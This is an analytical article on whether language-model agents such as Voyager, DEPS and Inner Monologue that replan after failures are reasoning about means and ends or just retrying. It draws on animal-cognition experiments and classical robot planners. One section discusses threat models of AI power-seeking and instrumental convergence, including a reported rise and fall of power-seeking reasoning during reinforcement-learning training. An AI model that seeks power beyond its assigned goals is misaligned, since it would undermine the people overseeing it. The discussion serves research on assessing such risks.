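# Replanning after failure in language-model agents: flexible means-end reasoning or retrying?

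## What replanning after failure is, and why it is taken as evidence about goals

Replanning after failure, or failure-driven replanning, means making a new or revised plan because a step of the old one failed. Since about 2022, researchers have built it into AI agents that use a large language model, a program trained to continue text, to decide what to do next. These agents play computer games, act in simulated households, control robots in real kitchens and do programming tasks. When an agent recovers from a failure, it can seem to want something and to be working out another way to get it. People disagree about whether it really is doing so, and the answer matters for predicting how far AI systems will come to pursue goals nobody intended.

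Voyager is an agent that plays the video game Minecraft by running short programs written by the language model GPT-4. In one round shown in *VOYAGER* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2023), the agent has to make a stone shovel. The program fails and two messages come back: the shovel needs two more sticks, and the sticks need two more planks. GPT-4's next program counts the sticks in the inventory, then the planks. If there are too few planks, it mines an acacia log, which neither message mentions, and turns it into planks before making the sticks and the shovel.

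Two details affect how much credit the model deserves. The researchers wrote the messages, which are not part of Minecraft, into the functions that GPT-4's programs call, so that a failed crafting attempt would return the name of the missing ingredient. GPT-4's diagnoses were not unprompted either, because the researchers gave it standing instructions to explain why the last program had failed, then set out steps, then write code.

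### The parts of such an agent

Most of these agents split the work between a planner and a controller. The planner is the language model, which proposes subgoals or writes the program to run. A subgoal is an intermediate result that the task requires, such as having four sticks. The controller is the lower-level skill that carries out one subgoal. In a robot, it might pick up a block and put it down elsewhere. In Voyager, ready-made functions for mining, crafting and walking take the controller's place.

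*Describe, Explain, Plan and Select* (Wang, Cai and colleagues, 2023) puts this in symbols for its Minecraft agent, DEPS. Given a task *T*, the planner produces a list of subgoals *g*₁, …, *g*ₖ. At each moment the controller chooses an action *a* according to a policy π(*a* | *s*, *g*), a learned rule for choosing actions based on the current state of the game, *s*, and the current subgoal, *g*. A sample plan for making a wooden axe has five steps: mine three logs, make twelve planks from them, make four sticks from two of the planks, make a crafting table from four more, and make the axe from three planks and two sticks.

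The scaffold is an ordinary program that runs the loop around the model. It assembles the model's input, executes its output, collects the errors and limits the number of attempts. Voyager's scaffold allows four rounds for each task. After each round, a separate call to GPT-4 checks whether the task is done. After four failures, the scaffold records the task as failed and requests a different one.

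Early language-model planners had no such loop. They queried the model once and executed the resulting plan from start to finish. Huang, Xia and colleagues (2022) point out in *Inner Monologue* that this assumes every step succeeds. That assumption is less likely to hold as plans get longer. Getting a diamond in Minecraft, for example, takes at least thirteen subgoals in the right order, according to Wang, Cai and colleagues. If each of thirteen steps had a 95 percent chance of being right, independently of the others, the whole plan would be right only about half the time.

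The alternative is to revise the plan on feedback. Huang and colleagues compare this to a person at a locked door who tries a key, notices that it does not fit and tries another. They gave their robots' planner text reports as the robots worked, and they describe two kinds of recovery, retrying a step that failed by chance and changing the plan when the step could not have worked. DEPS also has the model explain the failure. After a plan fails, its scaffold adds to the earlier prompt a description of what happened and the model's own account of why the plan failed, called the self-explanation or diagnosis. The model then writes a new plan from the full prompt. Wang, Cai and colleagues included the self-explanation because they think that telling the model only whether a subgoal was completed often does not give it enough information to correct the plan.

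### Prompting and reinforcement learning

Prompting a language model means giving it a text and letting it write what comes next. The text can include a role, a task, the state of the world, some worked examples and a required format for the answer. *Test-Time Mixture of World Models for Embodied Agents in Dynamic Environments* (2026) gives a short example for a simulated household. It begins "You are a home robot agent", lists ten skills such as opening, heating and cleaning things, and asks for one skill after the word "Action:". Prompting does not change the model's weights, the numbers set during training. In Voyager, each call also starts afresh, so GPT-4 has information from the previous round only if the scaffold puts it back into the prompt.

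In reinforcement learning, the agent acts and receives a number called the reward, and a training procedure adjusts the policy's weights so that actions leading to more reward become more likely. *Reinforcement Learning: A Survey* (Kaelbling, Littman and Moore, 1996) illustrates this with an imaginary exchange in which the agent picks one of four actions and receives 7 units, then picks again and receives minus 4, without being told why. *Reinforcement Learning: An Overview* (Murphy, 2024) describes the aim as a policy that maximizes the sum of expected rewards, which is a case of maximizing expected utility, the textbook model of rational choice. But this is the aim of the training, and the resulting policy, which maps situations to actions, may or may not contain anything like a represented goal.

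*Reflexion* (Shinn, Berman and colleagues, 2023) replaces this kind of training with written diagnosis, which takes fewer resources. After a failed attempt, the model writes a note about what went wrong and the scaffold adds it to the next prompt, while the model's weights stay the same.

The two methods overlap. The low-level skills that a language model calls on may come from reinforcement learning, and developers now commonly use reinforcement learning to finish training reasoning models, rewarding answers that a program can check, for instance in mathematics and coding. So language models are usually contrasted with policies trained purely by reinforcement learning, such as a game-playing network that never learned from human text.

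### Minecraft and ALFWorld

Minecraft is one of two test beds that recur in this research. The game has no set final goal. Its landscape is large and randomly generated, and players need wooden tools to get stone ones, stone tools to get iron ones, and iron tools to get diamond ones. Most failures have a definite cause, such as a missing ingredient or the wrong pickaxe, and there is often more than one way to get around it. For example, a player who needs a bed would normally get wool from a sheep or take a bed from a village. Wang, Cai and colleagues describe a situation where neither is in reach, and the efficient solution is to kill a spider, make wool from its string, and use the wool to make a bed.

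*ALFWorld* (Shridhar, Yuan and colleagues, 2020) provides text versions of 120 simulated kitchens, bedrooms, bathrooms and living rooms. The six types of task are putting one object somewhere, putting two objects somewhere, examining an object under a light, and cleaning, heating or cooling an object before putting it away. The agent reads a description of the room and issues commands such as opening a drawer or taking a mug from a desk. Finding the object is often much of the work, since a mug could be in any of a dozen cupboards.

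When a command fails, ALFWorld returns only "Nothing happens", whether the agent named the wrong object or phrased the command badly. The agent therefore has to work out the cause itself, whereas Voyager's GPT-4 could read it in the feedback it received. Shridhar and colleagues found that an agent that always chose its top-ranked command tended to repeat the same mistake, so they had the agent generate alternative wordings after a failure and try one. This helps an agent get unstuck without diagnosing why the command failed.

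### Two readings of a recovery

On the means-end reading of the shovel example, the agent holds the outcome fixed, works out what stands in the way, and chooses its means accordingly. An agent with this capacity, called means-end flexibility, should go after the spider when there are no sheep and go back to sheep when there are some, keeping the bed as its goal throughout.

In *Language Agents Reduce the Risk of Existential Catastrophe*, Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini argue that language agents such as Voyager distinguish means from ends, and that reinforcement-learning agents often fail to. Their main example is an experiment by other researchers, who trained a policy to open chests with keys in a world with many chests and few keys. When the policy was moved to a world with many keys and few chests, it kept collecting keys as though keys were the goal. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini argue that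 a language agent told to open chests would pick up only as many keys as it needed. They base this on what GPT-4 can be made to understand about keys, and did not test a language agent in the same way.

On the retry reading, a scaffold repeatedly prompts the model for another candidate until one works or the attempts run out. The target outcome stays fixed during this process because the scaffold includes the task in every prompt. In the purest form, blind retry, the new attempt uses no information about the failed one, and success depends on having enough tries.

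The new shovel program was probably not a blind retry. Wang, Xie and colleagues ran the code-writing model at temperature zero, where the same prompt gives nearly the same answer every time, so the program most likely changed because the prompt did. But the new prompt included a message giving the missing item and the quantity. A model trained on thousands of crafting recipes can get from "two more planks" to a log without much practical reasoning. A weaker version of the retry reading, in which the agent makes repeated attempts with hints from outside, is therefore harder to rule out.

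It is also not always clear that the agent kept pursuing the same outcome. In another round from the same paper, the error was that no item called an acacia axe exists, and the agent's next program made a wooden axe. The agent may have corrected a misnamed goal or changed its goal. An agent might also reason its way past one obstacle and get past the next by retrying.

### The connection with AI risk

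The background dispute is about whether capable AI systems will seek power by default. The argument that they will rests on instrumental convergence, the idea that some things, including power, are useful for almost any final goal, so an agent that chooses effective means will tend to pursue them whatever it ultimately wants. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, finds some truth in this idea but doubts how much it helps anyone predict. The argument also needs agents that pursue outcomes. Krakovna and Kramar (2023), in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, explicitly assume that the agent learns a goal during training. Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, questions whether training produces such agents, and guesses that the machine learning of that time more naturally produced something closer to a bundle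 of reflexes. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, argues that the leading defences of instrumental convergence do not establish a version strong enough to support the conclusion about power-seeking. Some of this can now be tested by experiment. Alparslan, Tanwisuth and Petterson (2026), in *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR*, followed one model through its training and found that the share of its answers showing power-seeking reasoning rose from 25 percent to 46 percent early in reinforcement learning, then fell to 12 percent by the end.

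Recovery from failure bears on whether a language model is the kind of agent that Carlsmith's argument about AI risk assumes. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021) restricts its argument to systems capable of what it calls agentic planning, meaning that they use a model of how the world works to make plans that serve their objectives, and then carry those plans out. Carlsmith's example is a person who plans a trip from New York to San Francisco and then takes it, whereas pulling a hand off a hot stove is closer to a reflex. A language model that writes an excellent business plan on request does not qualify unless it does so in order to select outputs that promote its objectives. A first plan from a language model is therefore weak evidence of agentic planning, since the model can recite something like the recipe for a wooden axe, which is all over the internet.

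An agent's behavior after its plan fails should be more informative about its goals. Grace imagines a machine that reliably tidies a house by following a huge number of if-then rules. It works in the conditions its rules cover, but there is no reason to expect it to find new ways to tidy the house when the usual ones are blocked. An agent that does find new ways around obstacles it has not met before is behaving more like Carlsmith's traveller than like this machine.

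Even a clear case of flexible replanning would not yet be evidence that training gives a model goals of its own by default, because a user typically supplies a language agent's goal. Voyager's instructions, for example, gave it the overall aim of discovering as many different things as possible. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini count skill at reaching assigned goals as good news, because a language agent's goal is a sentence that people can read and change.

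There is also no established way to reliably attribute goals to language-model agents, as *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) acknowledges. The study put an agent in a grid world, compared its moves with the best possible ones, and tried to read a map and a plan from the model's internal activity. It concluded that behaviour alone is not enough to characterise how an agent represents and pursues its objectives.

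## How to tell means-end reasoning from retrying

Psychologists faced this problem with animals long before it arose with software. In 1890 William James proposed that the mark of a mind is pursuing future ends and choosing means to reach them. Iron filings fly towards a magnet, but if someone covers the poles with a card, the filings press against the card and never go round it. Romeo, with a wall between him and Juliet, climbs the wall. He keeps the same end and changes his path as often as he has to, whereas the filings follow a fixed path that reaches the magnet only if nothing is in the way.

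A system can pass this test without means-end reasoning. James also reports an experiment on headless frogs. If someone puts acid on the frog's right knee, the frog wipes it off with its right foot. If the experimenter has amputated that foot, the frog will often use the left one. Some physiologists of the time took this as a sign of purpose in the spinal cord. But the frog may have a second reflex that takes over when the irritation continues, and a single successful recovery isn't enough to tell the two explanations apart. An agent with a ready-made list of fallbacks would also pass.

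### Detours

Blocking the usual route in different places, so that different alternatives become correct, can help distinguish planning from working through a fixed list of fallbacks. Edward Tolman and Charles Honzik did this with rats in 1930, using a maze with short, medium and long routes to food. The short and medium routes shared their last stretch. A block early on the short route left the medium route as the best option, while a block on the shared stretch left only the long route. A rat that fell back on its next most practised route would have taken the medium one in both cases, but most of the rats switched to the long route when they found the shared stretch blocked. *Spatial Learning and Action Planning in a Prefrontal Cortical Network Model* (2011) reproduces the rats' choices with 40 simulated animals that learned the maze's layout and planned routes through it, so this kind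 of planning can produce the behaviour.

In a better-known experiment from 1946, Tolman, Ritchie and Kalish gave rats twelve trials on a roundabout route to food, then blocked it and added a fan of new paths. The rats tried a few inches of nearly every path before choosing one, most often the path that ended about four inches from where the entrance to the food box had been. But a lamp at the food end shone back along the last stretch during training, so a rat could have learned to head for the lamp, which weakens the evidence. Kim (2022), in *A historical examination of the evidence for cognitive maps*, adds that there were follow-up studies that, as far as Kim knows, no psychology textbook has mentioned.

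An animal that fails to make a detour may still have a goal. Wolfgang Köhler watched a dog keep pushing at a small wire fence when food was right behind it, though the dog only had to walk round. *Detour Behavior of Mice Trained with Transparent, Semitransparent and Opaque Barriers* (2016) attributes such failures to difficulty in holding back the direct approach. Success can also be misleading. *The detour paradigm in animal cognition* (2017) lists many studies in which animals improved over repeated trials, so the first trial is more informative than the tenth, when a detour may be a habit.

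### Two tests of goal-directed action

Anthony Dickinson and Bernard Balleine developed a stricter standard. Following their work, *Translational studies of goal-directed action as a framework for classifying deficits* (2014) defines a goal-directed action as one that combines knowledge of what the action causes with the value of that outcome. Experimenters can test these two components separately.

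To test whether an animal's actions depend on how much it values the outcome, experimenters make the outcome less desirable. *Effects of Outcome Devaluation on the Performance of a Heterogeneous Instrumental Chain* (Balleine, Paredes-Olay and Dickinson, 2005) describes an early experiment of this kind, from 1981. Hungry rats learned to press a lever for sucrose pellets. For some rats, the experimenters then paired eating the pellets with an injection that made them ill. The other rats had the pellets and the illness at separate times. When the rats returned to the lever, those that had come to dislike the pellets pressed less. The lever delivered no pellets during this test, so the rats could not learn from it that pressing now led to something unpleasant. They had to combine what they had learned about the lever with what they had separately learned about the pellets.

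To test the causal half, experimenters break the link between action and outcome by delivering the food whether or not the animal presses. According to *The nucleus accumbens as a nexus between values and goals*, animals then press less, even though the food is as good as before.

The results can be mixed. Rats with a little training on a simple task stop working for spoiled food, while rats with a lot of training may carry on. Sensitivity to the reward's value can also differ between steps of one sequence. Balleine and colleagues trained thirsty rats to perform two actions in a row for sucrose and then made them ill. The next day the rats performed the action closest to the reward less often but kept up the earlier one, which fell only in rats that had tasted the sucrose again since the illness. This fits the account in Dickinson and Balleine (1994), *Motivational Control of Goal-Directed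 Action*, in which hunger and thirst control such behaviour through two processes, one of them an association between surrounding cues and the reward. An agent made of a planner and a controller could be similarly uneven, with a flexible planner directing rigid skills.

An animal can also stop a failing action without understanding what causes what. Heyes and Dickinson (1995), in *Folk Psychology Won't Go Away*, describe a pigeon that had learned that a small visual signal meant food, and pecked at the signal. The experimenters then cancelled the food whenever the pigeon pecked. The pecking died away, so the food came back, which set off the pecking again. This cycle happened twice in forty trials. Anyone who saw only the pecking die away would have thought that the pigeon had corrected its mistake.

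### Replanning without language or learning

Computer programs have met James's criterion for more than fifty years by using means-ends analysis, a technique Allen Newell and Herbert Simon introduced in the late 1950s in their General Problem Solver. The program compares the present state with the goal and picks an action that would reduce the difference. If the action requires a condition that doesn't yet hold, meeting that condition becomes the next subgoal.

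STRIPS, a planner for a mobile robot at the Stanford Research Institute, worked in much the same way. For each action, the programmers had written down what must be true beforehand and what the action makes true or false. *Learning and Executing Generalized Robot Plans* (Fikes, Hart and Nilsson, 1972) gives the example of fetching a box from the next room. Pushing the box through the door would achieve the goal, but the robot must first be in the room with the box. Being in that room becomes the subgoal, and going through the door achieves it.

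A companion program, PLANEX, monitored execution. For each step, it stored the facts that had to hold for the rest of the plan to work from there. After every action, it checked these sets of facts, starting from the end of the plan, and executed the step belonging to the latest set that held. This let it skip steps that had become unnecessary and repeat steps that had failed. If no set held, it called STRIPS for a new plan. The stored plans had variables in place of particular doors and boxes. In one example, the robot is in the second of three rooms and finds the door to the third locked. PLANEX may then be able to reuse the first part of the plan with different rooms filled in, and send the robot through a fourth room.

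So replanning after failure needs neither a language model nor any training. STRIPS holds a goal fixed and chooses means to it, but only in a world of rooms and boxes that its programmers described. Later planners of this kind still needed help interpreting new information, which Wilkins (1984), in *Monitoring the Execution of Plans in SIPE*, assumes reaches the program already in logical form. A language-model agent has to interpret an error message or "Nothing happens" itself, usually without a complete list of what each action does.

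PLANEX could also get stuck. Suppose a push fails because someone has bolted the box to the floor, and the robot's model of the world doesn't include bolts. The same facts still hold after the failure, so PLANEX keeps applying the same rule and repeating the push.

### The Sphex wasp

The classic example of such a loop is the digger wasp Sphex. In the version that became famous in cognitive science, the wasp brings a paralysed cricket to her burrow, leaves it at the entrance, inspects the burrow, then comes out and drags the cricket in. If someone moves the cricket a few inches during the inspection, she brings it back to the entrance and inspects the burrow again. One observer moved the cricket forty times, and the wasp never pulled it straight in. Douglas Hofstadter coined the word "sphexish" for behaviour that seems intelligent but is mechanical.

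Keijzer (2013), in *The Sphex story*, traced the anecdote to its source and found it misleading. Henri Fabre, who reported the forty repetitions in 1879, also tried the trick on another colony, where the wasps took the cricket straight in after he had moved it a few times. Jane Brockmann later tested 31 wasps, moving the prey up to fifteen times for each. Twelve repeated the inspection every time, ten broke out of the loop, five gave up looking for the prey and four did not finish for other reasons. The repetition may be useful, because some wasps use the trip inside to turn round, and Brockmann thought that prey could easily get stuck if a wasp pulled it in backwards.

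For decades, cognitive scientists retold the story of the wasp that repeated its routine forty times, but they left out the wasps that broke the loop. It is easy to make the opposite mistake with software agents by generalizing from a striking recovery in a demonstration, which does not show how often the agent recovers or what it does in unpublished runs.

### Five ways to respond to a failure

Suppose a household agent has to warm some milk, and the microwave does not start. Its possible responses, roughly in order of how much they require it to work out, are:

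1. Repeat the action. The agent presses the start button again.
2. Draw a new attempt. The scaffold requests another plan from the model without telling it what happened, and the new plan may or may not involve the microwave.
3. Supply a precondition that the feedback names. The display reads "close door", and the agent closes the door.
4. Infer a cause that the feedback does not name, and change the means. The display is dark and the kitchen light does not work either, so the agent concludes that the power is out and uses the gas stove.
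5. Revise or drop the goal. The agent serves the milk cold, or reports that it cannot warm it.

The best response depends on the kind of failure, so responses further down the list are not always better. If the button sometimes sticks, the failure is transient, and pressing again is sensible because the same action may work. In a power cut, the failure is systematic and will recur until the agent changes its means. If nothing in the house can warm milk, the agent should give up. But an agent that serves cold milk when there is a working stove has changed its end to suit its means, which is the reverse of what Romeo does.

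Voyager's repair of the stone shovel falls between supplying a named precondition and inferring something unnamed, because no message mentioned the log.

A response doesn't show how the agent arrived at it. An agent that writes a new plan without knowing what went wrong may choose the stove by chance. Before crediting an agent with working out that the power was off, we would want to know how often it would have chosen the stove anyway.

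### How far blind retrying gets

Suppose each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, regardless of what happened in the others. A single attempt fails with probability 1 − *p*, so *k* attempts all fail with probability (1 − *p*)ᵏ. The chance of at least one success is therefore

1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ.

With *p* = 0.3, the success rate is 30 percent after one attempt, 51 percent after two, 66 percent after three and 76 percent after four. A scaffold that allows four rounds, as Voyager's does, could therefore more than double an agent's success rate even if the agent learned nothing from its failures. The scaffold only needs a way to tell when an attempt has worked, so that it can stop.

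Curves from real tests usually rise more slowly than this because some tasks are harder than others. Suppose an agent has a 60 percent chance of solving each task in one half of a test and no chance on the rest. Its average for a single attempt is still 30 percent. After four attempts it will have solved 97 percent of the easier half and none of the harder half, or 49 percent overall instead of 76. The tasks left after a failure are disproportionately hard. In this example, about 71 percent of the tasks that remain after one attempt are impossible for the agent, so the success rate on second attempts drops to 17 percent. For *k* above 1, the formula is a concave function of *p*, so its average over a mixture of tasks is lower than its value at the average *p*.

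Putting the average success rate into the formula therefore overestimates how well blind retrying does. On the mixture above, the formula gives 76 percent of tasks solved in four attempts, but blind retrying actually solves 49 percent. An agent that uses its feedback and solves 60 percent would therefore appear worse than blind retrying when it is actually better. It is safer to run blind retries on the same tasks and count the successes.

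The attempts may not be independent either. At temperature zero, which Voyager uses, blind retries would be nearly identical and would look useless, so a fair comparison needs some variety among them. In Minecraft, a failed attempt can also leave the agent with something useful, such as a log. The next attempt then starts closer to the goal even if the model knows nothing about the last one.

Diagnoses also take time and computing power. If writing and reading them doubles what each round uses, four rounds with diagnoses use as much as eight without them. With *p* = 0.3 on every task, at least one of eight attempts without diagnoses succeeds 94 percent of the time.

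### Five tests

A recovery could come from means-end reasoning, retrying with outside hints, or blind retrying. Five tests can help separate these explanations, which predict different results.

| Test | Means-end reasoning | Retrying with hints | Blind retrying |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does informed retrying beat blind retrying at equal cost? | Yes, especially on systematic failures | Yes, if the feedback names the fault | No |
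| Does the content of the diagnosis matter? | Yes, true diagnoses help and false ones mislead | Only the outside feedback matters | No |
| Does the response fit the kind of failure? | Yes, if the agent can find out the cause | Only if the feedback gives the cause away | No |
| Can the agent find means that nobody named? | Yes, more often than by chance | No more often than by chance | Only by chance |
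| Does recovery survive unfamiliar rules? | Yes, if the agent can discover the rules | Only as far as the feedback states the rules | Only by chance |

These tests mostly concern the causal half of Dickinson and Balleine's standard. Testing the value half reveals less about a language agent, whose goal a user can change by editing a sentence, than about a policy whose goal isn't written down.

If an agent outperforms blind retrying with the same amount of compute, that rules out only blind retrying as the explanation. Experimenters can vary the feedback to find out where the advantage comes from. Binary feedback is only a pass or fail signal. Placebo feedback is a notice that the attempt failed, without the reason. Diagnostic feedback comes from outside the model and identifies the fault, such as a missing ingredient. If the agent improves only with diagnostic feedback, whoever wrote the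 messages deserves much of the credit.

Experimenters can test whether the content of the diagnosis matters by deleting the model's explanation, or by replacing it with a false one or one from a different task. If the agent does equally well, its success did not depend on the written diagnosis. The model could still have worked out the fault while writing the new plan, so this result is stronger evidence that the explanation was unnecessary than that the agent did not reason about the failure. If the agent instead follows a planted falsehood to the end, its plans depend on the diagnosis, but it does not check the diagnosis against the world.

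Tolman and Honzik's maze tested whether a rat's response fit the failure, and a similar design can test language-model agents. A robot's gripper may come up empty because the block slipped, or because someone glued the block to the table. An agent that always changes its plan will look clever if the test includes only glued blocks, so the test should also include blocks that slip, where changing the plan is wasteful. An agent cannot always identify the cause after one failure, and a sensible one might try again once or twice before changing its approach, so a fair score has to cover several attempts.

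It is hard to test whether an agent can find a means it was never told about, because someone has usually described that means somewhere. An agent that makes a bed from spider string may have worked out the steps itself, or it may be repeating a tip from a game guide in its training text. Experimenters can keep such tips out of the prompt and the error messages, but they can rarely be sure what a large model was trained on.

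Testing a model under unfamiliar rules avoids much of this difficulty. Heyes and Dickinson argue that animals must also be tested in unusual conditions, because evolution has fitted their behaviour to their usual surroundings, where it will look rational whatever produces it. Training on human text fits a language model to ordinary Minecraft in a similar way. In a modified game where sticks come from stone, a model that does not know about the change would probably start with planks and fail, however good its reasoning. What it does after that failure is therefore more informative than its first attempt.

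The agent also needs a fair chance to discover the new rule. Heyes and Dickinson note that switching rats from hunger to thirst changes how they work for a sucrose solution, but only if they have already had a chance to drink it while thirsty. An experimenter who skipped that step would have seen no change and wrongly concluded that the rats' behaviour was not goal-directed.

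## Recovery inside a task: robots and Minecraft

Inner Monologue, DEPS and Voyager, the best-known demonstrations of replanning after failure, date from 2022 and 2023. Their language models are long obsolete, so their success rates don't show what agents can do today. But the three papers set the pattern for later agents, and they include prompts and tables that readers can use to estimate how much of each recovery came from the model and how much from repetition or outside hints.

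### Inner Monologue

Inner Monologue's planner writes one action at a time. After the controller carries out each action, the scaffold adds a short report to the prompt, and the model continues the text with the next action. Huang and colleagues compared several kinds of report. A success report indicates whether the last action succeeded, and an object description lists the things in view. In simulation, they also tried a progress report, which lists the parts of the goal that the robot has achieved.

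In one set of tests, a real robot arm at a table had to either finish a three-block tower with two blocks already stacked or sort toy fruit and bottles onto separate plates. The arm was normally quite accurate, so the researchers added random errors to its movements. The robot succeeded in 20 percent of runs when the planner received only a list of objects at the start. Updating the list raised this to 45 percent, reporting whether each action had succeeded raised it to 40 percent, and doing both raised it to 90 percent, or 18 runs out of 20.

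Most of this improvement does not require new means. Huang and colleagues attribute the failures without updated lists largely to objects that the camera could not see at first, such as the bottom block of the tower. Without success reports, the usual problem was that the planner did not repeat a missed movement. The misses were random by design, so repeating the movement was the right response. The prompt also taught the model to do this, because every worked example with a failed action showed the robot trying the same action again. In one, the robot tries to put a red marker in a green bowl three times before it succeeds.

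In a mock office kitchen, a wheeled robot with one arm worked on requests such as putting a Coke in the top drawer or bringing something to clean up a spill. In some runs, people deliberately made its skills fail. Trying the same skill again could fix some of these failures, but others required a different skill. The baseline was SayCan, an earlier system whose planner considers how likely each skill is to work but gets no feedback afterwards on whether it did.

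With disturbances, SayCan never completed a drawer task. Success reports raised the completion rate to 44.4 percent, and adding object descriptions did not change it. The drawer results fit retrying, since a success report contains no information about what went wrong. On tasks that combined moving around the kitchen with handling objects, success reports raised the rate from 0 to 25 percent, and adding object descriptions raised it to 75 percent.

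That second increase is better evidence of a change of means. In one of the prompt's examples, the robot has to move a drink and goes to pick up a water. The report lists tea, grapefruit soda and chips, and the robot picks up the grapefruit soda. A planner with a list of the objects present can switch to another one that meets the request. But a person wrote the lists during the tests, because Huang and colleagues wanted them to be accurate. The object descriptions also raised success on the same kind of task from 50 to 75 percent when nobody interfered, so some of the benefit may have come from better first choices. The samples are also small. The 120 kitchen runs were divided among three systems, three kinds of task and two conditions, so each percentage is based on fewer than seven runs on average.

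In the paper's most striking recovery, a single case, someone asked the robot to put any two blocks in a purple bowl. It tried to lift a purple block that the researchers had made too heavy for it. Once told that the block was too heavy, the planner proposed finding a lighter one and completed the task. The goal stayed the same, since the request was for any two blocks, although Huang and colleagues describe the planner as proposing a new goal. The planner had no example of this in its prompt, but the hint gave it the cause of the failure, which is the hard part to work out when a gripper fails to pick something up. Huang and colleagues add that such behaviour was more consistent in some kinds of case than in others.

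The simulated tests show how far a robot can recover without a language planner. CLIPort is a neural network that takes a camera image and an instruction and produces one pick-and-place movement. Huang and colleagues trained a version of it by imitation, using 20,000 demonstrations covering four of their eight test tasks. CLIPort cannot detect when it has finished, so in one condition a program with access to the simulator's exact state signalled when to stop. The researchers added random noise to the camera images and the movements.

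With the stop signal, CLIPort beat the best version of Inner Monologue on three of the four tasks it had trained on. It put all the blocks in a given bowl in 94 percent of runs, against 56 percent for Inner Monologue. On the other two, it won by 32 to 26 percent and 32 to 30 percent, differences that could easily be chance with fifty runs each. CLIPort gets a new image before every movement, so if a block slips, it tries again from the new position. It can recover from random errors this way without diagnosing them. On the four tasks outside its training, CLIPort scored 0 percent on all four, while Inner Monologue scored between 6 and 86 percent. Inner Monologue was better at following new instructions, but these tests give little reason to think it was better at recovering.

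Progress reports worked better than success reports on all eight simulated tasks. At the start, the model lists the conditions that make up the goal, such as each block being in the top left corner. After each movement, the scaffold reports which conditions hold, and the model picks one that doesn't. If the arm knocks a finished block out of place, that block's condition drops out of the report and the model can put the block back. PLANEX, the robot program from the early 1970s, checked its stored facts after every action in a similar way. With progress reports, the goal stays fixed, but the scaffold does the checking, and one of the prompt's examples shows the robot returning a displaced block to its corner.

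In *CAPE*, Raman, Cohen and colleagues complained that the usual language-model planners of the time retried failed actions without resolving the cause. They instead had the model propose a corrective action whenever a precondition was not met. DEPS uses a similar idea in Minecraft.

### DEPS

When a subgoal fails in DEPS, a component called the descriptor turns the game's own data into a short text. It lists the steps that succeeded, the step that failed and what the agent is carrying. The language model then writes an explanation of the failure, and after that a new plan. Wang, Cai and colleagues write the update at round *t* as:

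*d*ₜ = *f*_DESC(*s*ₜ₋₁)

*e*ₜ = *f*_EX(*d*ₜ)

*p*ₜ = CONCAT(*p*ₜ₋₁, *d*ₜ, *e*ₜ)

*P*ₜ = *f*_LM(*p*ₜ)

Here *s* is the state of the game, *d* the description, *e* the explanation, *p* the prompt and *P* the plan. CONCAT joins the texts end to end. Each prompt therefore contains the one before it, including the model's earlier plans and explanations, until the prompt becomes too long for the model, which happened after seven or eight rounds.

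The selector then chooses among the possible next subgoals. It is a small network that predicts how many time steps each candidate would take, and it picks subgoal *g* with probability proportional to exp(−μ(*g*, *s*)), where μ is the prediction. In a savanna, for example, it sends the agent to an acacia tree because the nearest oak is far away. The agent's means then depend on its surroundings, as expected on the means-end reading. But the selector bases this choice on a trained estimate of distance and makes it whether or not anything has failed.

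The explainer's prompt contains three worked examples. In the first, the agent has tried to mine iron ore while carrying nothing. The sample answer is that iron ore requires a stone pickaxe, which the agent does not have and needs to craft first. The other two examples, about making a stone pickaxe and making sticks, have the same form. The prompt supplies the form of the explanation, and the model has to fill in the missing item. This is harder than reading the item in an error message, as Voyager's model often could. It is not always much harder, since the failed step usually lists its ingredients and the description lists the inventory, so the model may only need to compare the two.

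Wang, Cai and colleagues print the full transcript of one attempt to get a diamond, with seven failures and seven new plans. In the first plan, the agent collects two cobblestones for a pickaxe, although the next line lists three as the amount needed. After fixing that, the agent finds that a stone pickaxe cannot mine diamonds. It plans to make an iron one, but has no furnace. It then has too little cobblestone for the furnace, then too little iron, then no sticks. Each new plan still ends with the diamond, as expected, since the scaffold asks the model to replan the task. The model adds whatever the last plan lacked but does not check the rest for similar mistakes. For example, when it adds an iron pickaxe made from three ingots, it plans to mine only one piece of ore.

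One of the seven explanations, that the agent could not make a furnace because it had no crafting table, is false. The description just before it lists a crafting table. The attempt failed because the plan had not listed the table as the tool for making the furnace. The new plan lists it and works, so a wrong diagnosis can evidently lead to the right repair when it involves the right object.

Explanations of this form do not suit failures where nothing is missing. The controller, which learned by imitation, mined an oak log within its time limit in only 39 percent of attempts, and iron ore in 40 percent. Many failures must therefore have been transient, and retrying was the sensible response, but none of the explainer's examples shows this. DEPS completed 70 percent of its iron-stage tasks, such as making minecarts, hoppers and rails, in a text-only version of Minecraft that keeps the recipes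 but needs no controller. It completed 13 percent in the graphical game. Wang, Cai and colleagues conclude that the controller was the main limit on the harder tasks.

They also measured how success depended on the number of replanning rounds, with 30 runs of each task. The table gives the success rates in percent. The last column roughly estimates how often blind retrying would succeed within eight attempts, using 1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ, where *p* is the success rate without replanning and *k* = 8.

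| Task group | No replanning | 1 round | 3 rounds | 5 rounds | No set limit | Eight blind attempts (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic items, such as a door | 28.6 | 50.6 | 68.1 | 79.8 | 79.8 | 93 |
| Simple tools | 37.1 | 71.2 | 71.4 | 79.2 | 79.5 | 98 |
| Hunting and food | 15.1 | 20.1 | 40.3 | 40.8 | 62.4 | 73 |
| Stone and digging down | 15.9 | 17.4 | 48.3 | 50.7 | 53.3 | 75 |
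| Armour and shields | 3.2 | 3.2 | 3.2 | 15.2 | 29.2 | 23 |
| Complex tools | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.1 | 1.9 | 13.8 | 4 |
| Iron stage | 0.6 | 2.3 | 2.9 | 2.9 | 12.6 | 5 |

With five rounds of replanning, success on basic items rose from 28.6 to 79.8 percent. Five rounds of replanning amount to six attempts, and if each had an independent 28.6 percent chance of success, at least one would succeed about 87 percent of the time. Repetition could therefore account for the whole improvement on the four easier groups. On the three harder groups, DEPS did better than we would expect from repetition alone.

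Blind retrying also does not easily explain the shape of the curve on the hardest tasks. Independent attempts would add the most at the start and less each time, but most of the gain on complex tools and iron-stage items came after the fifth round. The diamond transcript suggests that corrections accumulated from round to round. If a task has seven hidden requirements and each new plan meets one more, the agent gets no credit until it has met them all.

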